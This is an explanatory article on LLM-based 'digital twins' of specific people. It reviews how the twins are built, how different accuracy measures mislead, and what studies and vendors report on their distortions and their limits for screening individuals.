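# Simulating specific people to predict and screen their behaviour: accuracy, uses and risks

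## What a simulation of a specific person is

A simulation of a specific person is a computer program that predicts how that person would answer a question or make a choice. Builders today usually use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model material about one person, such as an interview, survey answers or emails, and instruct it to answer as that person would. Researchers and companies commonly call the result a digital twin. Companies question twins instead of survey panels, social scientists try out experiments on them, and the CIA has built chatbots that imitate foreign leaders for its analysts to use.

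Organisations were predicting individual behaviour long before language models existed. Insurers, lenders, police forces and employers use risk scores, which are numbers from statistical models that have learned from past cases to predict one outcome, such as an insurance claim or an arrest. Most of the systems that now screen people, meaning that they help decide whom to hire, insure, investigate or exclude, produce these scores and don't simulate anyone. Digital twins might allow organisations to screen an applicant by asking a model of that person what they would do. Whether this could work depends on how accurate the twins are, and "accurate" has several meanings, some much less impressive than others.

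### How a twin is made

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) documents the method in detail. The Stanford-led team recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money.

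To ask the twin a question, the software inserts the person's full transcript into the prompt (the text a model reads before it responds), adds an instruction to imitate that person, and then adds the new question (Stanford HAI, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, 2025). The researchers record the model's answer and compare it with the real person's. The model itself doesn't change, and the same one is used to simulate all 1,052 people, one transcript at a time.

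The comparison is worthless if the model can look up the answer, so researchers test twins on held-out questions, whose answers they have kept from the model. Park and colleagues also dropped survey questions from the test when they overlapped with something else the participant had discussed or answered. For the personality test, they withheld every answer in the same category as the one they wanted to predict.

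Fine-tuning is the main alternative to a long prompt. The builder trains the model further on a person's own messages, essays or transcripts, which adjusts its internal parameters towards that person's tone and preferences. A builder can also add retrieval, in which the software searches the person's documents for relevant passages each time a question comes in. Researchers also use "fine-tuning" to mean training a model on many other people's answers to the very question they want to predict, which has more in common with a risk score than with a simulation of one person.

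Every method of simulating a specific person leaves out much about them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "a lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person. The word "twin" is used whether the inputs are a handful of facts or hundreds of survey answers.

### Personas and risk scores

A twin built from very little information is close to a demographic persona, which is a simulation given only general facts such as age, sex, education and party. A persona of a 58-year-old Republican nurse gives the same answers for every 58-year-old Republican nurse. Personas are the baseline for twins, because interviewing someone is only worthwhile if the resulting twin is more accurate than a persona based on their demographics.

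A model given hundreds of facts about a person can still lean towards the answers typical of people with a similar profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis of digital twins that had each received up to 500 of a person's own survey answers. A few profile variables predicted the twins' responses better than they predicted the real people's responses.

A risk score, by contrast, requires records of past outcomes. A car insurer needs data on many past drivers, including which of them made a claim. A statistical model finds the combinations of factors, such as age and mileage, that went with claims, and applies them to the next driver. This model can predict only claims. A twin needs no record of outcomes, and one can ask it about anything, including a claim, a job offer, a vote or a new flavour of yoghurt. Doing without outcome data need not reduce accuracy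 much, at least on survey questions. In tests by Park and colleagues, a conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to each question reached 72.6%, while the best twins reached 72.8% without that training.

This flexibility makes a twin's accuracy harder to check. An insurer can check a claims score against thousands of past drivers and know roughly how often it errs. When a twin answers a new question, there are no past results on that question to check against, and its answer will read just as fluently if it is wrong. An executive at CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, said in IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026) that twins go further than the conventional machine-learning models of customers the company has used for years, because they predict "why" as well as what. But the "why" is also a prediction, and someone would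 have to check it against the customer's actual reasons.

### The dispute over the name

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, and some philosophers think it should not be used outside that field. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace it to aerospace, where it meant a computer model of a vehicle that changes continuously as data arrive from the real one. By that standard, a car's dashboard display is a twin, but a static 3D model of the car is not, however precise. A language model with last spring's interview in its prompt is not a twin either, because it does not update when the person loses a job or changes their mind.

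Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems don't qualify as "twins" even in the weakest sense, which requires only that the output be plausibly recognisable as the person's own. They also worry that some people will take the word literally, such as bereaved users of chatbots that imitate the dead, or families deciding on treatment for a patient who can no longer speak. Another group of ethicists, Voinea and colleagues, dislikes the term for the opposite reason: a twin is a separate individual who happens to be similar, whereas these systems are meant to simulate one particular person. They propose "AI SIM", for AI Simulated Mind. Annoni and colleagues think that name overstates what the systems do even more than "twin" does, and consider "role-playing system" more honest.

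In *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the term "digital twin" for models that scientists can update, test against interventions and show to have failed. Survey twins do reasonably well on the last condition, since they can get any held-out question wrong. They do worse on updating, although a builder could add new data to the prompt at any time. The term is still used for them.

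### What "accurate" means

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Five employees rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and two models predict their ratings.

| Person | "I am honest at work" | "I prefer to work alone" | "Taking office supplies home is fine" | Average-answer model, all three statements | Second model, office supplies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
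| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Eva | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 |

The average-answer model rounds the mean rating of each statement (4.8, 3.0 and 1.2) and predicts that rating for everybody. It contains no information about any individual.

*Exact accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the real answer. The average-answer model gets 11 out of 15, or 73%.

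*Normalised accuracy* adjusts for human inconsistency. People often change their answers when asked again two weeks later, and it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match Ana's answers more often than she repeats them herself. If the five employees repeat 12 of their 15 answers, their test-retest agreement is 80%. Dividing the model's 73.3% by 80% gives a normalised accuracy of 92%.

*Correlation across questions within one person* measures whether the predictions rise and fall with that person's answers from one question to the next. A correlation of 1 means they move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ben answered 5, 3, 2 and the model predicted 5, 3, 1, a correlation of 0.97. Everyone in the table has a correlation of at least 0.96, but only because nearly everyone claims to be honest and disapproves of taking the stationery.

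*Correlation across people* measures how well the model ranks different people on a single question. This is the measure to use for screening. An employer worried about pilfering wants to know who stands out on the statement about office supplies, and here that is Ben. The average-answer model predicts 1 for everyone, so it cannot rank anyone, and its correlation is undefined. The second model's predictions are one point too high for all five people, so its exact accuracy on that statement is zero. But its correlation across people is 1.0, and it is the only model that identifies Ben.

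Much the same is true of real surveys. On the American social survey that Park and colleagues used, random guessing matched 35% of people's answers, while always picking the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%. The participants' own test-retest agreement was 79.5%, so a guesser who ignores the individual has a normalised accuracy of about 75%. The best-known figure in this field is from an earlier analysis, where twins of the same participants replicated their answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves, according to Stanford HAI. The twins' advantage over the guesser is therefore about 10 percentage points.

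Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied this problem in four public datasets by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Ben's 2 on office supplies is the average of 1.2 plus a deviation of 0.8. They found that much of the accuracy reported in simulation studies comes from predicting the averages, and that the models explained little of the deviations. The deviations were not mostly noise. Some of the stable part was a general tendency to answer high or low, but the part specific to particular questions was about 8.5 times as large (in variance), and the language model captured only about 10% of it. The researchers still could not capture most of it when they supplied more detail about each person, switched to other models or trained them on people's real answers.

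It therefore matters which correlation a study reports. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a much lower correlation than an earlier twin study, but notes that the earlier study computed its correlation across questions for each participant. Researchers more often want the correlation across people, because they ask who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. Accuracy and correlation can also give very different impressions of similar twins. *Synthetic Personalities* reports a normalised accuracy of 88% for twins built from Columbia University's survey of about 500 questions per person, while *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an average correlation of 0.20 for such twins in a larger set of studies.

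All the measures in the table compare one set of answers with another. None of them measures *predictive validity*, the correlation between a prediction and a later outcome, such as job performance or an insurance claim. Ben disapproves of taking supplies slightly less than the others do, but he may never have taken any. To measure predictive validity, someone would have to record the predictions and compare them with what people later did.

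### Who sells simulations

Simile, a California startup, sells twins of real people. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, is first author of the Stanford study, and his co-authors Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang are co-founders of the company. Some of the main academic evidence for twins therefore comes from people with a financial interest in them. In July 2026 Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Clients, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, use the twins to test reactions to products and brands, and pay more for larger panels. The polling company Gallup, a Simile partner, treats the combined answers of a bank of agents as an approximation to a random sample, but still considers surveys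 of real people the most appropriate method for official statistics.

CVS Health has the largest reported project, with twins of some 400,000 people, which it built partly to learn why patients stop taking their medicines. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* describes how researchers had the twins weigh pharmacy features against each other, then questioned the twins of patients who were not taking their medication. Trust in the pharmacy came out as one of the strongest influences, and answers to the follow-up questions pointed to confusing instructions and anxiety about refills. The company also uses the twins to test messages and digital products before launch.

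These twins are probably based on much less information about each person than the Stanford ones, which drew on two-hour interviews. CVS Health (2026) reports 2.9 million consented responses from more than 400,000 participants, or about seven each, though the company adds customer records to some of its simulations.

According to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, Simile itself reports accuracy of 85% to 99%, depending on the scenario and the population. CVS Health, which also invests in Simile, reports up to 95% agreement between the simulations and findings it already had. Neither figure measures how well the simulations distinguish one customer from another. This may not matter much when CVS Health chooses between two reminder messages, because it needs only the group's reaction and errors about individuals can cancel out. It matters more when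 an employer screens applicants, because errors about other applicants do not make up for wrongly rejecting one person.

Aaru, Simile's best-known rival, builds elaborate personas rather than twins of specific people. Its *How a simulation works* states that a simulation "does not claim to predict one person's next act". Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, reports that each agent has attributes including an age, an income, a zip code and a gender, and that a simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Aaru's clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the accounting firm EY.

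EY had Aaru recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors and reports a median correlation of 90% across 53 questions. That result describes the sample as a whole, and errors on single questions can still be large. In the survey, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. In Aaru's simulation, the figure was about 40%. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told Roytburg that the share who actually do is 20% to 30%. If he is right, the simulation reproduced the survey answer poorly but predicted heirs' behaviour better than the survey did.

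These companies describe uses only for groups of customers or voters, but no technical barrier prevents using the method on one person. Simile's *Developer Quickstart* explains how programmers can turn "a description of an individual" into an agent that answers multiple-choice, numerical or open-ended questions. An employer could write such a description from a CV and a few social media posts, without interviewing the applicant.

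## Tests against people's own survey answers

Research groups at Stanford and Columbia have each built digital twins of more than 1,000 Americans and compared the twins' answers with the people's own. Each group's latest results give a normalised accuracy of 92%, although their conclusions sound incompatible. The Stanford group reported in 2024 that its twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, while the Columbia group calls twins "funhouse mirrors".

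### The Stanford twins

The 85% figure comes from the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o worked from the interviews alone. The study tested the model on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that covers subjects such as abortion, gun permits, religion and government spending.

The version from November 2026 uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a stricter test, without the 27 survey questions that the interviewer had more or less already asked, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Leaving them in would have raised the interview twins' accuracy by three points. The new version also tests twins made from a person's other survey answers, with or without the interview. These are the results on the remaining 150 questions:

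| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% |
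| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The demographic persona, which uses age, gender, race, party and political ideology, is only about a point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and survey answers account for 16 points of the combined twin's 92%. The combined twins close about two-thirds of the gap between the personas and the participants' own consistency (12.4 of 19.1 points).

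Participants also wrote a paragraph about themselves, as they might for a stranger. Simulations based on these paragraphs reached 59.7% accuracy, below those based on the interview and slightly below those based on the five demographic facts. If an employer built an agent from a few lines of an applicant's CV, it would probably be no more accurate. But a simulation may not need the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

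The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). The researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the test questions. Before this training, it scored 69.0% with the same interviews and surveys. When they trained it with only demographic facts about each person, it scored 62.2%, so even a model that has learned how other people answered needs detailed material about the individual.

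Switching to a better language model did not increase the twins' lead over personas. On the same 150 questions, GPT-4o scored 65.6% with interviews and 56.2% with demographics. Opus 5.5 raised both scores by about four points, so the lead went from 9.4 points to 9.0.

To find out how the interviews help, the team had Opus 5.5 search 200 transcripts for the answer to each survey question. It found about 10% of the answers stated outright and 41% either stated or implied. Some implied answers required hardly any guessing, such as that a person who has been on disability for 17 years has no supervisor at work. The share stated or implied was 70% for facts about people's lives but only 26% for political attitudes and votes. On questions where the transcript gave no clear basis for an answer, the interview twins still scored 5 points higher than the demographic personas, and the researchers cannot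 fully explain why.

This evidence is not all equally strong. The researchers published their plans for the interview comparison in advance, but added the survey twins, the combined twins and the fine-tuned models later. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before their company, Simile, existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Personality, rankings and money

Park and colleagues also had the twins predict scores on the Big Five, a standard personality test that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Interview twins reached a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for demographic personas and 0.95 for the participants' own retest. These correlations are calculated within each person and can be high even for a demographic persona. The correlation across people was 0.56 for the interview twins and 0.86 for the retest.

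On single survey questions, the twins could also have high accuracy but a low correlation across people, or the reverse. The GPT-4o interview twins were right 97% of the time on whether a person uses a computer, but the correlation was only 0.12. Nearly everyone in an online study uses a computer, and the twins could hardly pick out the exceptions. On how often a person prays, the twins chose the exact answer only half the time, but the correlation was 0.75. They often missed by a category or so but still ranked people well by how often they pray.

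The twins did worst on five economic games, the only part of the study in which participants' answers could cost them money. In one game, each participant decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. In another, they chose how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among four players. Participants could earn bonuses of up to $10, depending on the choices.

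The researchers put the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off the predictions were. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Demographic personas had an error of 0.27, interview twins 0.28 and combined twins 0.29, and the differences between the simulations were not statistically significant. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone.

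Self-reports helped a little with ranking people within each game. The average correlation across people was 0.11 for combined twins and 0.04 for personas, compared with 0.44 for the participants' retest. But Opus 5.5 found a basis in the interviews for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how far people act on those values when money or reputation is involved.

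### The Columbia twins

The Columbia group first created a public dataset for building and testing twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in three online sessions early that year. The questions included personality tests, anxiety and depression scales, reasoning problems, choices about risk, and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The participants repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth session so that the researchers could measure how consistently each person answered.

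The Columbia group scores accuracy more leniently than the Stanford team. If a person answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 5, the Stanford team counts the twin's answer as wrong. The Columbia group divides the one-point error by the scale's six-point range and subtracts the result from 100%, which gives a score of 83%. By this measure, Toubia and colleagues found that people were 81.7% consistent with themselves.

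The first twins from this dataset were 72% accurate, or 88% after normalisation. But the test consisted largely of famous behavioural economics experiments, which may have been described in the language model's training data. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore invited members of the same panel back for 19 more studies, many of them new or unpublished. They registered their plans and 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share an article or how likely they were to apply for a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with the person's 500 answers in its prompt. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*.

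The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. Random answers scored 62.9%, which is 77% of the participants' consistency on the earlier questions. Personas with only demographic information were almost as accurate as the full twins, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The full twins were also no better than the personas at estimating the whole group's average answer. Their estimates missed by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people.

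The personal data did improve the correlation across people, but it was still low, averaging 0.20. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured some real information about individuals on almost every outcome, though usually not much.

Peng and colleagues give an example in which personal data improved the ranking of people with little gain in accuracy. The outcome was how strongly people felt a lack of control. Demographic personas had a correlation of 0.105 and an accuracy of 89.2%. With the full personal data, the correlation rose to 0.555 but accuracy only to 90.7%.

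The researchers picked this outcome because the contrast was unusually sharp, so 0.555 is far from typical. The dataset contains 43 questions on anxiety and depression, and the answers probably helped the model a good deal to predict who would feel powerless.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins' answers differed systematically from people's. Park and colleagues later checked their own simulations for the same problems, with mixed results.

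The Columbia twins were too alike, a problem the researchers call *insufficient individuation*. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of an "empty" simulation, which had no information about anyone (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1), than to those of the people the twins were meant to imitate (0.252).

Stanford's combined twins did better here. Their answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and an empty simulation's 64% of the time, compared with 61% and 75% for demographic personas. Their answers still had only 87% of the spread of the participants' answers. This makes experiments on twins misleading, because an effect looks larger when the people in each group differ less from one another. In five psychology experiments, the combined twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9,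 and the researchers attribute a bit over a third of the inflation to the reduced spread.

*Stereotyping* is a related problem. The Columbia twins' answers were closer still to those of demographic personas, at a distance of 0.132, even though the twins had hundreds more facts about each person. In the Stanford study, twins made from an interview alone were also slightly closer to the demographic prediction than to the person's own answers. Twins made from both the interview and survey answers agreed slightly more often with the person (73% of the time) than with the demographic persona (69%).

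Accuracy also varied between groups of people, which Peng and colleagues call *representation bias*. The twins in their study were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues found the lowest accuracy among people who had not finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000. Detailed self-reports helped these groups, narrowing the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups from 6.9 points for demographic personas to 2.7 for combined twins.

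The two studies disagree about political moderates, whom Stanford's interview and combined twins predicted worst. Part of the reason may be that Columbia's scoring gives partial credit for near misses, which favours people who answer near the middle of a scale. In the Stanford study, moderates were also among the participants whose own answers changed most over the two weeks, as were the least educated and the poorest, so some of what looks like bias against a group may be inconsistency in its members' answers.

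Newer Stanford results complicate Park's early claim, in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, that interviews make models less likely to fall back on generalisations about race. With GPT-4o, the gap in accuracy between racial groups was smaller for interview twins than for demographic personas (2.2 points against 3.4). With Opus 5.5 it was larger (3.6 points against 1.8), although the participants' own consistency differed between racial groups by about as much.

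The Columbia twins' answers were also skewed towards particular opinions, a distortion the researchers call *ideological bias*. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare. They also viewed technology more favourably, objecting less to online ad targeting and hiring by algorithm. An employer who asked applicants' twins about automated screening would therefore get a more favourable answer than the applicants would give. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in their simulations. Most of those simulations did show excessive trust in other people, but the ones made from interviews alone did not.

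The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*, meaning that twins know more and reason better than the people they imitate. The Columbia twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they made fewer of the usual errors in decision-making. One exception was people's tendency to stick with whatever option is preselected, which the twins reproduced strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. They probably reproduced the classic result because descriptions of it were in their training data.

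Park and colleagues report that detailed self-reports did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games, though the term fits those games loosely. In one game, participants could send money to a stranger, the researchers tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. Strangers returned enough that sending everything would have earned the most, but the combined twins sent 52% on average, compared with 68% for the people and 50% for an empty simulation. The twins seem to have stayed near the model's default rather than calculated the most profitable choice.

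Twins were also worse at predicting answers to questions on which people feel pressure to look good. Peng and colleagues saw signs that the twins gave the respectable answer more often than the people they simulated. Anyone using twins to detect dishonesty or prejudice would be relying on this kind of question.

To test whether experienced users could allow for these distortions, the Columbia group asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and twins. The actual effect fell within the statistical margin of their forecasts in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins.

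### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams found that demographic personas achieved most of the accuracy of twins. But the Stanford twins scored 12 points higher than personas, while the Columbia twins scored almost the same as personas. Several differences between the studies could have contributed to this discrepancy.

The Columbia personas were harder to beat than the Stanford ones because they included 14 facts about each person, such as income, education, religion and employment, rather than five. The Columbia scoring also leaves less room for improvement, because a guess near the middle of a scale gets most of the marks.

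The choice of model probably matters less. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Their best result came from GPT-4.1 with random variation turned off, which raised the average correlation only to 0.23. They did not test Opus 5.5, but in the Stanford study that model improved the personas as much as the twins.

Interviews don't seem to explain the Stanford twins' success either, since Stanford's survey twins did as well as its interview twins on the General Social Survey. But those survey twins had an easier task than Columbia's, because they were given the person's other answers to the same survey. A twin predicting someone's view of premarital sex between adults, for example, already had that person's answer about sex between teenagers. The Columbia twins had to use answers to personality scales and reasoning problems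 to predict answers to questions about news articles, privacy or luxury goods.

This difference in the questions is probably the most important one, and the Stanford results support that. On survey questions with ordered answers, the combined twins had a correlation across people of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the participants' retest. Park and colleagues used a method that corrects for coarse answer categories and usually gives higher values than an ordinary correlation, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.64 and Columbia's 0.20. In the economic games, where the same twins had little relevant information, their correlation was 0.11, lower than Columbia's average. The Columbia twins did much better than usual on lack of control, a subject close to questions the participants had already answered.

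A correlation of 0.20 also looks stronger when compared with the results of other methods on the same data. Peng and colleagues gave each person's 500 answers to a conventional machine-learning model and trained it separately for each outcome on other participants' responses. The model needed responses from about 180 people to match the correlation that the twins achieved without any, and even with 650 it stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the data, because 500 answers about a person's character, abilities and habits contain only limited information about how that person will respond to something new.

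An organisation that already holds such answers can use the twins to rank people roughly on a new question without running a study first. If it had to collect the 500 answers for this purpose, at about two hours per person, it would do better to ask people the new question.

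## Tests on new situations, unusual people and free text

Ahn and colleagues calculated that giving everyone the average answer to each question would have a normalised accuracy of 92.6% in the Columbia group's first test, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The average answer also beat the language model by one to two points in the other three datasets they examined: the Columbia group's later studies, an American election survey and a collection of social science experiments.

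The comparison slightly favours the average answer, because finding that average requires putting the question to other people, while the twins' predictions don't. But other tests have to show whether a twin captures the person or only a well-informed average.

The twins resembled their own person slightly more than they resembled a stranger. In the Columbia group's later studies, the predictions explained 4.4% of individual differences, but this fell to under 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the predictions between participants.

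Twins can also come close to a group result without predicting how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 classic experiments from the Columbia dataset. In one, the way the options were framed shifted people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' choices by 0.94. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003.

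The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins did not reproduce the group effect. Even there, adding the twins' predictions to the human data would have improved precision by at most as much as recruiting 7% more people.

### Why more detail adds so little

According to Ahn and colleagues, 500 answers about a person help so little because people's tastes and opinions are so specific. Someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and neither preference follows from a general description of their character.

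Such question-specific reactions make up most of the lasting differences between people, and the twins captured only about a tenth of them. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%, which shows that much more was predictable.

A profile can help predict someone's answer to a question only if it contains something relevant to that question. The question-specific part of the twins' predictions explained 13.4% of the variance between people on the ten Columbia questions about whether participants supported various policies. It explained 0.4% on 29 questions about other things, although people's individual reactions to those were almost as stable.

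Zhang and Ma (2026) found something similar in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, where twins filled in a personality test. Twins given only the answers most closely related to the personality traits did nearly as well as twins given the person's full record. Demographic facts helped much less, as did answers to reasoning problems and a pricing exercise.

The profiles may also contain information that the language model fails to use. Ahn and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same records, and it explained 15.4% of individual differences in the first Columbia dataset, while the twins explained 5.3%. But the statistical model had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers which facts mattered for each question.

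Fine-tuning can make twins differ more from one another without making them more accurate about individuals. After the Columbia group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But most of the added variety was unrelated to the real people, and the model captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences as it had before.

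The Stanford team's fine-tuned model did improve, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the test questions, which seems to explain the improvement. In the collection of social science experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of individual differences in studies it had trained on and 0.7% in new studies.

### Predicting changes of mind

Employers and insurers usually want to know how someone will react to a situation they haven't faced yet. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this by asking language models to predict how people's opinions would shift. They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. Each participant filled in questionnaires and explained to a chatbot their views on healthcare, surveillance and zoning (rules about what people may build where).

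The test has 1,742 questions. Of these, 356 are about the person's current beliefs, such as whether they think more reliable technology would increase or reduce support for surveillance cameras. The other 1,386 are about reactions to a new circumstance, such as how the person's opinion would change if the camera operators kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem.

| Source of the predictions | Current beliefs | Reactions to new circumstances |
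|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's material on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best result from any model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

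The raw percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted near misses as correct for reactions (within two points on a 10-point scale, or one on a 5-point scale). Normalised accuracy, which partly corrects for this, was 91% for current beliefs and 80% for reactions. The best models closed about 62% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency for current beliefs, but only 38% for reactions. These figures are rough, since the retest included only 13 people.

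The models' main mistake was predicting that opinions would stay the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's opinion would change. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time.

Interviews improved GPT-4o's predictions only when they came from the person being simulated and covered the topic being predicted. GPT-4o predicted current beliefs no better with the person's interview on another topic than with demographic facts alone. Its accuracy on reactions was just 39.3% when it had another participant's interview on the same topic. An employer who simulated an applicant from their published opinions on housing might therefore learn very little about how that applicant felt about workplace monitoring.

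Longer interviews did not reliably help either. Going from five question-and-answer pairs to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, which could be due to chance, and changed accuracy on reactions by less than one point. On each topic, the full interview gave the single best predictions of reactions for only 2 of the 54 participants. Li and colleagues found that many people gave their most important reasons early and then elaborated. This fits the Stanford result that deleting 80% of an interview lowered accuracy by only about two points.

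The newest models in this test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may be better at predicting changes of mind. But much of the difficulty probably comes from the material, as it did with the Columbia surveys.

Zhang and Ma studied changing circumstances using an American survey in which the same people answered questions repeatedly between April 2020 and January 2021. They gave some twins the date and information about the pandemic at that time, gave others no such information, and gave others a description of an invented pandemic. The models usually recognised the information, but for most of them accuracy barely changed (it stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% for one model). This is only weak evidence that circumstances don't affect twins' answers, because the twins' profiles already included the person's answers to questions about the pandemic from the same period, and the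 date may not have added much.

### People far from the average

Screening mostly aims to find unusual people, such as the applicant who will steal or the driver who will crash. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions are accurate for such people. They gave four language models the posts of 125 Facebook users, averaging about 870 words per user, and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each user would. They compared the models' Big Five scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the users' real scores.

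GPT-4's low error on openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, is weak evidence that it could infer the trait from users' posts. Its average error was 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the scores of a large earlier sample, but two smaller models had an error of only 0.47 without reading any posts. The users were mostly open-minded, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that assumed everyone was open would rarely be far off.

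GPT-4 was less accurate for users with lower real openness scores. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. For that last group, it did worse than the random draws.

A low average error therefore doesn't prove that a model can predict individuals. The few people it gets badly wrong hardly affect the average, but they may be the ones an employer or insurer is looking for.

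Reading the posts helped in some cases, most convincingly when GPT-4 predicted agreeableness. Its predictions improved on its guesses without the text, especially for people with low scores. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models each user's real trait scores. Only GPT-4 produced questionnaire answers that convincingly matched people with unusually high or low scores, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So the smaller models' difficulty was partly in using the information they had about a person.

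All four models are old, and each outer quarter contains only about 31 people. Di Cursi and colleagues did not report correlations, arguing that the narrow range of scores can make correlations look low even when the errors are small. It is therefore unclear whether the models could at least rank the users correctly.

Zhang and Ma found the same pull towards the average in every task they tested on the Columbia data. The twins tended to underestimate high answers and overestimate low ones, with larger errors for more extreme answers. Any forecaster with little information will do this to some extent, because a guess near the middle is the safest. As a result, the twin of an unusually anxious or reckless person will tend to look ordinary.

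How well the twins appear to perform also depends on the comparison. On the Columbia tasks, their accuracy was between 68% and 72%, and the correlations within each person were medium to large. But the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

### Better results from household data and calibration

The best results from a broad survey outside the United States come from Germany. *Synthetic Personalities* reports on twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984, built from up to 766 answers per person. On 183 held-out questions, the twins reached an accuracy of up to 78.8% and a correlation of up to 0.59. The researchers calculated the correlation across people for each question, then averaged the results. The 0.59 figure is about three times the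 Columbia group's average.

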